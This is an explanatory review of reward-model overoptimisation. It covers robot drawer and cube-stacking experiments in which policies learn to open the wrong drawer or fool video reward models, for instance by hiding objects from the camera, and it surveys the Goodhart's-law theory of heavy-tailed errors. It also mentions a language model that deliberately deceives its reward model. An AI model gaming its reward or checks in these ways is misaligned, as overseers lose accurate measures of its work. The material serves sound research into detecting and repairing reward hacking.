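The last column is each product divided by their sum, 2.08. The share of successes rises by about 13 percentage points and the share of wrong-drawer attempts by about 9, while the share of other failures falls by the combined amount. Someone who watched only the success rate would miss the increase in wrong-drawer attempts and think training had gone well.

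Luo and colleagues note that the same condition applies to sycophancy in language models, where a flattering answer becomes more common if it scores higher than the average answer.

### The drawer experiment

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested these predictions in *CriticHack*. A simulated robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. These labels come from the drawer positions in the simulator, so they don't depend on any reward model.

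The researchers used a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of arm movements. They trained all 252 million parameters of its denoising network with PPO, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. They compared the policy before and after training, using the same 512 random seeds for both. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward that measured how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

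They tried two other learned rewards. RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. The training recipe from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) deducts one point per step, gives back some of that for predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the success probability passes .6.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
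|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control shows that the policy could learn the task without learning to open the wrong drawer, using the same optimiser, starting policy and amount of training. Policies trained on Robometer and on true completion also ended about equally far from the starting policy, at roughly 2.5 and 2.3 nats per decision, so the difference doesn't come from one of them having moved further.

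The table pools five runs each for Robometer and true completion, and three each for the other two rewards. Three more runs each on Robometer and completion gave the same pattern. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than completion, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12 points. All eight Robometer runs raised both success and wrong-object failures.

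The recipe's success detector was also unreliable. In a related set of drawer attempts, it fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, and about 60 steps earlier on the failures. A robot that opened the wrong drawer would therefore stop incurring the per-step penalty sooner than one that opened the right drawer.

Luo and colleagues also traced where the new wrong-object failures came from, using another starting policy on a different drawer layout and matching attempts by seed before and after training. Across five runs, of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened some drawer, as the growth rule implies. Wrong-object failures rose by 3.8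 points, a smaller increase than with the first policy. This test is less clean than the first because the policy had already had some training on learned rewards, including Robometer's.

The researchers then ran the policies trained from the first starting point on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, with no further training. Each condition got 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25. It is therefore fairly clear that Robometer training led to more of these failures on the real robot, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

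The tilt predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts using their individual scores, and chose β so that the mean reward rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The fit was worse for other rewards. When they trained on Robometer's score multiplied by the output of a separate success classifier, the tilt predicted a 27.7-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 15.5. The predicted size can be wrong because the tilt is the optimum for a given β, which 40 rounds of PPO may not reach, and because fine-tuning also produces movements that the starting policy never made.

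### When only the top scores matter

The growth rule compares averages, but averages stop being a good guide as optimisation gets stronger. The overall mean rises during training, so a class that starts above it may later fall below it. In the simplified drawer example, wrong-drawer attempts would peak at about 37% near 1/β = 9, then decline because successes score .03 higher and would slowly replace them.

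Real scores vary within a class, which can reverse this result, because strong optimisation favours whichever class reaches the highest scores, even if it does so only occasionally. Suppose one wrong-drawer attempt in ten scores .95 and the others score about .57, so that the class mean is still .61. Compared with constant scores, this variation raises the share of wrong-drawer attempts only from 23.0% to 23.5% at 1/β = 2. At 1/β = 20, it lowers the success rate from 69% to 2%, and the policy opens the wrong drawer 98% of the time.

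In the study that began from the second starting policy, Robometer scored 20,992 attempts, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring ones were wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues reached this second regime with simpler training. They froze the diffusion network and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into it. With so few options, a selector can concentrate quickly on the sequences that score best. When their five runs against Robometer on the drawer task are pooled, success fell from 19% of attempts to 7%, and wrong-object failures rose from 18% to 83%. Selectors trained on true completion succeeded 77% of the time, so good sequences were available. Training against Robometer thus produced the familiar form of overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls while the proxy rises. Under the tilt, this is a later stage of the process that had raised success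 and failure together.

In another task from the same experiments, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a blue cube stood nearby. The reward was the cosine similarity between the final camera image and the instruction, computed by the LIV model. Over four runs, training on this reward cut success from 32% to 6% and raised stacking of the blue cube from 28% to 69%. Training on true success raised success to 88% but lowered the similarity score. With a decoy cube close to red in colour, however, the same four runs showed no clear increase in wrong-object stacks, and neither did six runs with LIV on the drawer task.

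With 24 sequences, the tilt's predictions can be calculated almost exactly, so they make a more demanding test. Across 26 combinations of task, reward, training run and decoy, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. The researchers fitted 1/β to each run's gain in reward, so the formula only had to predict how outcomes would change for that gain, not how far training would go.

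### How good accuracy hid the error

Robometer's overall AUROC of .850 hid one of only .539 between successes and wrong-object failures, because the first figure is a weighted average that contains the second:

.850 ≈ .17 × .539 + .83 × .914

The weights are the shares of the two kinds of failure, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and .914 is the AUROC against the others. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Over all the attempts in that study, the AUROC against wrong-object failures was .372, which means Robometer usually scored a wrong-drawer attempt above a success, but the overall AUROC was still .813.

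Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer was responding to by scoring the same videos under different instructions. When the instruction was "open the middle drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .68 and those that opened only the top one averaged .62. When it was "open the top drawer", the middle-drawer attempts still scored higher, even though they were now wrong. Their average rose to .75, while that of the top-drawer attempts slipped to .60. When it was "pick up the cup", all the attempts scored about .01. The scores therefore reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but did not correctly reflect which drawer the instruction named.

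The reason is probably its training data. Liang and colleagues built Robometer from a general vision-language model and over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. The network learned to estimate progress and success, and to pick the better of two videos. To tie its scores to the instruction, they took two videos with different instructions, kept one of the instructions, and set the target progress for the other video to zero. But two videos from such a varied collection usually differ in many ways, such as the robot, the room and the objects. The network can then often pick the video that matches the instruction without checking which of several drawers moved, much as CLIP can match a caption by recognising a single object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

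Lee and colleagues had come closer to this when they trained RoboReward. Most of their videos showed successful robots, so they kept each video and wrote new instructions for which it would be a failure or a partial success. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get partial credit for the instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, and none for the instruction to clean the pot. They also cut some successful videos short. On a benchmark of 2,831 attempts that people had checked, training with these additions reduced the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 1.45 points to 0.85 on the five-point scale.

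RoboReward-8B failed to distinguish one drawer from another when Luo and colleagues tested it with the instruction to open the top drawer. It rated attempts that opened the middle drawer at 4.91 and those that opened the top one at 4.83. Liang and colleagues had already seen the smaller RoboReward model make similar mistakes on a real robot. It often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. In that experiment, success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, which Liang and colleagues presented as the more reliable signal. Luo and colleagues later found the same class of error in Robometer, on a task where the objects were harder to tell apart.

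General-purpose models make cruder mistakes. Lee and colleagues looked closely at Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robots, and found three telling cases:

- A robot failed to grip a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5.
- A robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it 2.
- A robot held a toy monkey in the air above a towel instead of putting it down, and the model gave it 5.

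When asked to describe the first video, the model described the furniture and the objects on the table correctly, but it also described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling the box, which hadn't happened. Lee and colleagues suggest that it filled in what usually happens in such videos from partial evidence. With this model as the reward, a real robot's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 45%. The rate reached 80% with RoboReward-8B and 90% with a person giving the rewards, although each figure comes from only 20 trials.

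Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation (.83) between a reward model's average accuracy and the final performance of robots trained against it. In three simulated tasks, they took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each one's average error on held-out attempts, and trained robots against it. This result does not contradict the drawer experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the success rate, which also rose on the drawer task. A reward model with a low average error probably helps a robot succeed more often, but its average error gives little information about which failures will become more common at the same time.

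Luo and colleagues measured how well the two kinds of evidence correlated with the change in wrong-object failures across five of their selector runs. The correlation was .80 for the growth rule's comparison of means and .10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Five runs are too few to put much weight on either number.

### A forecast made before training

Luo and colleagues made predictions about a second task, because explaining a result after the fact is easier than predicting it. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. Before each set of training runs, they fixed a prediction and the test for whether it held.

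The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position rather than its colour. If the two cubes swapped places, it mostly kept reaching for the same spot. Stacking the decoy therefore mainly replaced stacking the target, whereas on the drawer task, an attempt that opened the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt. For the cubes, the relevant comparison was thus between the mean scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

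Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second position. When the decoy was nearly red, position affected the score more than whether the cube was the right one. With the target in the first position, stacks of the decoy averaged .67 and stacks of the target .55, so the researchers predicted that stacks of the decoy would become more frequent. With the cubes swapped, the target averaged .73 and the decoy .52, and they predicted no increase.

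Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the first placement but fell from 18% to zero in the second, where task success reached 88%. The reward model, instruction and cubes were the same in both. Training on true success removed the wrong stacks in the first placement, so that placement hadn't made the task too hard to learn.

For the third forecast, the target went back to the first position, but training now mixed the nearly red decoy with a blue one. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so its average score across both decoys favoured the target's position. Because the policy made a single choice of position for both colours, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would not increase with either decoy. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 84%.

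The plain formula was not enough for these forecasts. Applied to each decoy separately, the tilt would have predicted that the share of target stacks with the nearly red decoy would fall in the mixed training, but it rose. In the swapped placement, a comparison with all attempts, which averaged only .34, would have raised a false alarm. The researchers avoided both errors by studying how the starting policy chose a cube. Someone who applied the rule without knowing which behaviours the policy trades off against each other could get the wrong answer.

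### A check and a repair

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before they start training:

1. Let the starting policy make one set of attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all of them with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect such failures to grow.

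The check used 120 to 512 labelled attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 attempts for a single training run. On a real robot, a person could label the attempts by watching videos. In the starting policy's trials on the physical arm, wrong-object failures averaged .59 and all trials averaged .10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

| Study | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing attempts | Expected to grow? | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
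|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target in first position | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in second position | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
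| Stacking, two decoy colours | about .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The check was right all nine times, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training. But the nine studies cover only two tasks and a few starting policies, with three to eight runs per learned reward, so they are far from nine independent tests. The check also covers only failures that somebody has thought to label. If a robot had found an entirely different way to get a high score from the reward model, its attempts would have been counted among the "other failures", where a low average could hide a few high scores.

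Stopping training early does not solve the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, successes and wrong-object failures rose together at every checkpoint, so stopping early reduced both. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" did not help either. Robometer scored the successful attempts higher under the wrong instruction than under the right one, so the subtraction ranked them below the wrong-object failures.

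Changing the video that the reward model sees did work. A simulator can restore the exact state of a scene at any moment. After each attempt, the researchers went back to the eight moments that Robometer would score, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, and rendered the images again. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer back where it had started and the middle drawer still closed. An attempt could no longer raise its score by moving the wrong object. The mean score of wrong-drawer attempts fell from .61 to .19, while that of successes fell only from .64 to .61.

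Training on this re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done badly, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and success rates were nearly equal.

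Two further experiments help to explain why it worked. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not reduce the problem, so the new rendering wasn't responsible for the improvement. A blunter rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, badly hurt performance on the drawer task. The starting policy had moved another drawer by more than a millimetre in 85 of its 88 successes, and after training on this rule the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

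The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction doesn't name. It doesn't correct errors about the named object, such as a full score for a drawer that never opened. The same study also tried multiplying Robometer's score by that of a success classifier. This gave similar results, but the classifier had to be trained on 384 labelled attempts at that particular task.

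### Perceived and true success

The robots in these experiments all started with some ability. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem, in which the robot starts with random movements and learns only from a model's scores of its videos. They tested several reward models on 40 tasks in four simulators and on one real robot. Their own model, also called SOLE-R1, briefly explains what has changed since the last step and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100.

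With SOLE-R1 as the reward, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the tasks. They reached that rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 and on about 5 with Gemini-3-Pro and its relatives. (GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro are general models from 2025.) With Robometer or RoboReward, robots had almost no success outside one of the simulators, although both reward models had helped robots that started from a trained policy.

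To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress score the reward model gave, averaged over attempts, and true success is the same average for the real reward. If both are low, the robot never found any behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and the signal was too weak to learn from. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has learned to exploit the reward model.

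Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro came from robots exploiting the reward model's errors. The robots learned to arrange the camera or objects so that these models scored the attempt as a success, for instance by hiding an object from view so that it seemed to have been lifted, or by holding the gripper close enough to suggest a grasp. Most failures with SOLE-R1 came from a weak reward signal. The researchers also sorted 100 attempts by hand according to the main error. In 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini-3-Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1, the reward model had reported a success that the video contradicted. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as the moment of contact with a button. Each percentage is based on few cases because the 100 attempts covered all the methods.

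The tilt may explain why exploitation is so common when a robot starts from scratch. Suppose random movements block the camera once in 100 attempts and complete the task once in 100,000, and the reward model gives both the maximum score. The tilt preserves the odds between behaviours with equal scores, so blocking the camera stays a thousand times more common at any optimisation strength. The trained policy is much more likely to complete the task if the starting policy already does so in 20% of attempts. The training in this study had no KL penalty, so the formula applies only roughly, but any method that learns from its own attempts will tend to find the easier behaviour first.

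The researchers also retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its data missing. Without the written explanations, its progress scores became flatter and noisier, and more of the failures came from a weak signal. When the robot videos in its training data showed only expert performances, some of them partly reversed, exploitation increased substantially. The robot could then raise its progress score by hovering near an object or lining up with it, because the training data included too few real attempts that came close and failed.

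## Goodhart's law and the size of rare errors

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is best known in the wording popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A robot that hovers near an object to collect progress points is a good example.

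Goodhart's law does not predict how badly optimising a flawed reward will turn out. Performance may improve a little less than hoped, level off or collapse, depending largely on how big the rare errors are and which behaviours they affect.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

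Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Some of a reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, such as those caused by a tired rater picking the wrong answer. The top-scoring answer out of a hundred is probably good, but random error has probably also raised its score, so its true reward tends to be lower.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the proxy was accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length stops improving them. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

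Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can use length to predict quality. A policy that pads its answers then scores higher without making them more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An example with a learned reward would be a language model that works out how the reward model scores answers and deliberately writes answers to deceive it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

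Approximation error is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law, because an optimiser only has to choose among behaviours using a score that is sometimes wrong. The causal kind also needs an optimiser that can change one feature while leaving the others alone. For example, best-of-n only picks from answers the policy already writes, and the longer ones may still be more informative, but policy training can teach a model to pad its answers.

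Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goal differs from the designer's. The boundary of this category is blurry, because Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where a designer ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's own search then causes extremal errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning fits this description.

### Noise alone

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let the proxy be X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is noise, and let both be normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of each other. Then

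E[X | proxy = x] = x·Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A behaviour with a proxy score of 3 therefore has an expected true reward of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is expected error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. The correction removes the forecast's bias but leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, so the optimiser makes the same choices. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others. If a second behaviour scores 3.5 with a noise variance of 1, its expected true reward is only 1.75, so the behaviour that scored 3, with an expected true reward of 2.4, is the better choice.

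Under the formula, every extra point of proxy reward adds 0.8 points of true reward, however far optimisation goes, so this kind of regressional Goodhart never makes the true reward fall. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, the true reward did eventually fall. They concluded that the fall had another cause, mostly extremal Goodhart.

Optimising a proxy reward can do serious harm only if the proxy is badly wrong somewhere. Suppose it is never off by more than 0.1. The behaviour with the highest proxy reward then has a true reward within 0.2 of the best possible, because the proxy can be at most 0.1 too high for that behaviour and at most 0.1 too low for the best one.

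### Why the tail of the error matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how often errors have to be large for this to happen. They also write the proxy as the true reward plus an independent error, but let the error follow different distributions. They then keep only the top fraction of behaviours by proxy score and calculate how proxy and true reward correlate within that fraction as it shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

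In one example, the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Exponential errors are memoryless, so the expected excess is the same whether the error is known to exceed 5 or 50. Once the selection threshold is above 1, a higher score therefore gives no further information about the true reward. If the average error is 0.1, the mean true reward of the selected behaviours levels off at 0.90, which is a weak Goodhart's law.

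Now give the error a power-law tail, so that errors above t have a probability proportional to t⁻³. An error that exceeds some level x then averages 1.5x, so the expected excess grows with x. Suppose the bar is a proxy score of 10:

- A worthless behaviour, with true reward 0, needs an error above 10. Such errors average 15, so its average score is 15.
- A perfect behaviour, with true reward 1, needs an error above 9. Such errors average 13.5, so its average score is 14.5.

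Among behaviours that clear the bar, the worthless ones score higher on average. A perfect behaviour is still more likely than a worthless one to clear it, by a factor of (10/9)³, or about 1.37. With a bar of 1,000, that advantage shrinks to 0.3%. As selection gets stronger, the mean true reward therefore rises at first and then falls back towards 0.5, the average with no selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from cases like this one. If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, this fraction is roughly the top half, and for 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, which is about what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

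The rule is far too strict in other cases. When the true reward and the error are both normal, the correlation among the top behaviours fades extremely slowly. If both have power-law tails and the true reward has the thicker one, the correlation approaches 1. Even where the error had the thicker tail, the harmful effect appeared in one calculation only beyond about the top one in four million behaviours.

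They also built a toy recommender system whose designer underestimates how strongly past recommendations change a user's taste. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal, which would reassure many engineers. Yet the setting that scored highest on the designer's measure scored only 986 on the real goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. This is one contrived simulation.

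### When errors depend on the true reward

These theorems assume that the error is independent of the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption in two cases. In the first, true reward and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a high bar m, the mean true reward of the selected behaviours is approximately

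m·(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the factor is again 0.8. If c is −0.4, the reward model tends to underrate good behaviours, so a behaviour must be even better to get a high score, and the factor rises to 1.33. If c is 0.4, the factor falls to 0.68. As long as the true reward varies more than the error, the factor is positive and the true reward keeps rising with the score.

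The correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected behaviours still goes to zero, because their scores are so close together that the differences are mostly noise. The proxy can therefore stop distinguishing between the top candidates while the group as a whole keeps improving, a combination Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. This means that the correlation alone can be misleading.

In the second case, the true reward is never negative, and the errors have a power-law tail and are largest for the worst behaviours. Very strong selection then drives the true reward towards zero, its minimum. A lighter tail makes this happen faster, because huge errors are rarer and only the very worst behaviours produce them. Doubling the bar eventually cuts the mean true reward to a quarter if errors fall off as t⁻², and to an eighth if they fall off as t⁻³.

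El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse example, in which the true reward falls without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of true reward.

| True reward | Error | Effect of ever stronger selection on true reward | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with a smaller variance | Keeps rising while the correlation fades | Benign |
| Bounded | Exponential | Levels off below the maximum | Weak |
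| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the starting average | Strong |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the correlation approaches 1 | No Goodhart effect |
| No lower limit | Power law, thickest for the worst behaviours | Falls without limit | Infinite |

The names are not quite standard. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases where the true reward goes to its minimum, so they would call the third row weak.

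### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning one that falls off more slowly than any exponential. For any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy then reaches the target within the budget. It does so by producing extremely overrated outputs on rare occasions and otherwise behaving as before.

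Suppose that errors above t have probability t⁻³ under the starting policy. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raise this to 0.1%, and scale everything else down slightly to make room. The KL divergence is

0.001·ln(0.001/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999·ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0345 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.03 nats

The change adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points to the expected proxy reward. The penalty coefficient β would have to be about 30,000 or more to offset this gain, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example. If the policy instead produces errors above one billion once in 100,000 outputs, the gain is at least 10,000 points and the KL divergence drops to 0.0005 nats.

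With an exponential tail, where errors above t have probability e⁻ᵗ, gaining the same 1,000 points would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how rare an output originally was. Under a power law, that logarithm grows much more slowly than the error, but under an exponential tail the two grow at the same rate.

The exponential tilt is undefined for heavy-tailed rewards. It weights each output by exp(r/β), and with a heavy tail the average of this weight is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

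A policy of this kind brings almost no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its mean must stay close to the starting value whenever the KL divergence is close to zero. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" is a strong word for a policy that is no better than before training. In the example, 99.9% of the outputs would be as good as before, and the theorem does not cover how bad the other 0.1% are.

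The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget. Improving ordinary answers uses up part of that budget, and once a few enormous errors supply most of the reward, the policy gains more by using the budget to make those errors larger.

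Light tails give the opposite result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for text, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts that they generated with Llama 7B-chat.

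The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The chat model's texts are the more relevant test because developers start from a chat model.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text, using a method that attackers use to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama would produce that sequence with probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 points of reward. At the same distance, a policy that favoured Llama's better answers would gain far more.

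This is decent evidence that these two models don't offer the easy exploit from the example, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The researchers also measured scores rather than errors. The two could differ if large errors and large true rewards happened to cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

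### How well the assumptions hold

The least realistic assumption is that the error is independent of the true reward. If the true reward is 0 or 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1, the reward model can only underrate successes and overrate failures, so the error depends on the outcome. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer's average error was −.36 for successes and +.61 for attempts that opened the wrong drawer. The theorem about heavy tails under a KL penalty doesn't require independence, but the reassuring results about light tails require it or something close to it.

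Kwa and colleagues give an example showing that selection on a proxy can fail even when the proxy is unbiased everywhere and every tail is light. The true reward is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 when it is inside. The noise produces extreme scores far more often than high true reward does, so almost all the top scores go to behaviours whose true reward is between −1 and 1. However strong the selection, the true reward can't get past about 1.

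Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. If reward models have light tails, independent errors shouldn't cause a fall. Perhaps the features that raise the error also make answers worse. But they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

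Many rewards are also bounded by design, which removes the danger from rare, enormous errors but not from common, moderate ones. Robometer's success probability stays between 0 and 1, and a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, so neither permits catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But a bounded score didn't protect the drawer robots, because wrong-drawer attempts were common from the start and scored about as well as successes.

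Limiting the reward can also cause errors. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that trades stocks. Profits and losses really are heavy-tailed, so if the designer caps the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A policy can learn to exploit enormous errors only if training samples them. In the worked example, an error above one million turns up once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A training run that samples a billion outputs has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing such an error, and the largest error it sees will typically be around 1,000. Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 to 0.1% takes about 0.013 nats of KL divergence and adds at least one point of reward. That is still a large gain for so little divergence, but far less than the 1,000 points for 0.03 nats possible with errors above one million. A policy could also learn from each overrated output to produce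 a slightly more overrated one, so the limit from sampling applies strictly only at the start of training.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never fully achieves its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops short, and that the objective never fully captures what developers want. Nobody can describe the resulting gap mathematically, so nobody can show that it differs from the gaps that lead to a strong Goodhart's law. They conclude that the strong form is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, that nobody can locate its breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation.

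The argument shows that the strong form is hard to rule out. The theorems don't establish that it is the default, because they also assume particular kinds of tails and dependence. The claim about the breaking point is better supported, since the outcome depends on rare errors that ordinary testing seldom reveals.

### A geometric account for sequential decisions

True reward can also rise and then fall without noise or heavy tails. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how this happens when an agent makes a sequence of decisions in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

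A policy can be described by a vector η that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. If the vector R lists the reward for each state and action, the policy's expected total reward is the dot product η·R. Plotted as points, the vectors for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random.

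A reward is a direction in this space, and optimisation moves the policy as far as possible in the proxy's direction. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of either that no policy can affect. If θ is 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

For example, someone walking on flat ground wants to get as far north-east as possible, but their compass leads them east, so the angle θ between the two directions is 45°. At first, each metre east also takes them 0.71 metres further north-east. Then they reach a wall that runs from north-north-west to south-south-east. If they follow it south-south-east, each metre takes them 0.38 metres further east but sets them back 0.38 metres in the north-east direction.

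The faces of the polytope act like the wall. While the policy is inside, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, as long as θ is below 90°. At a face, the policy can only slide along the surface, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In two dimensions, this happens exactly when the direction pointing straight out through the face lies between the two reward directions. A smaller θ narrows the range between them, so a more accurate proxy is less likely to lower the true reward.

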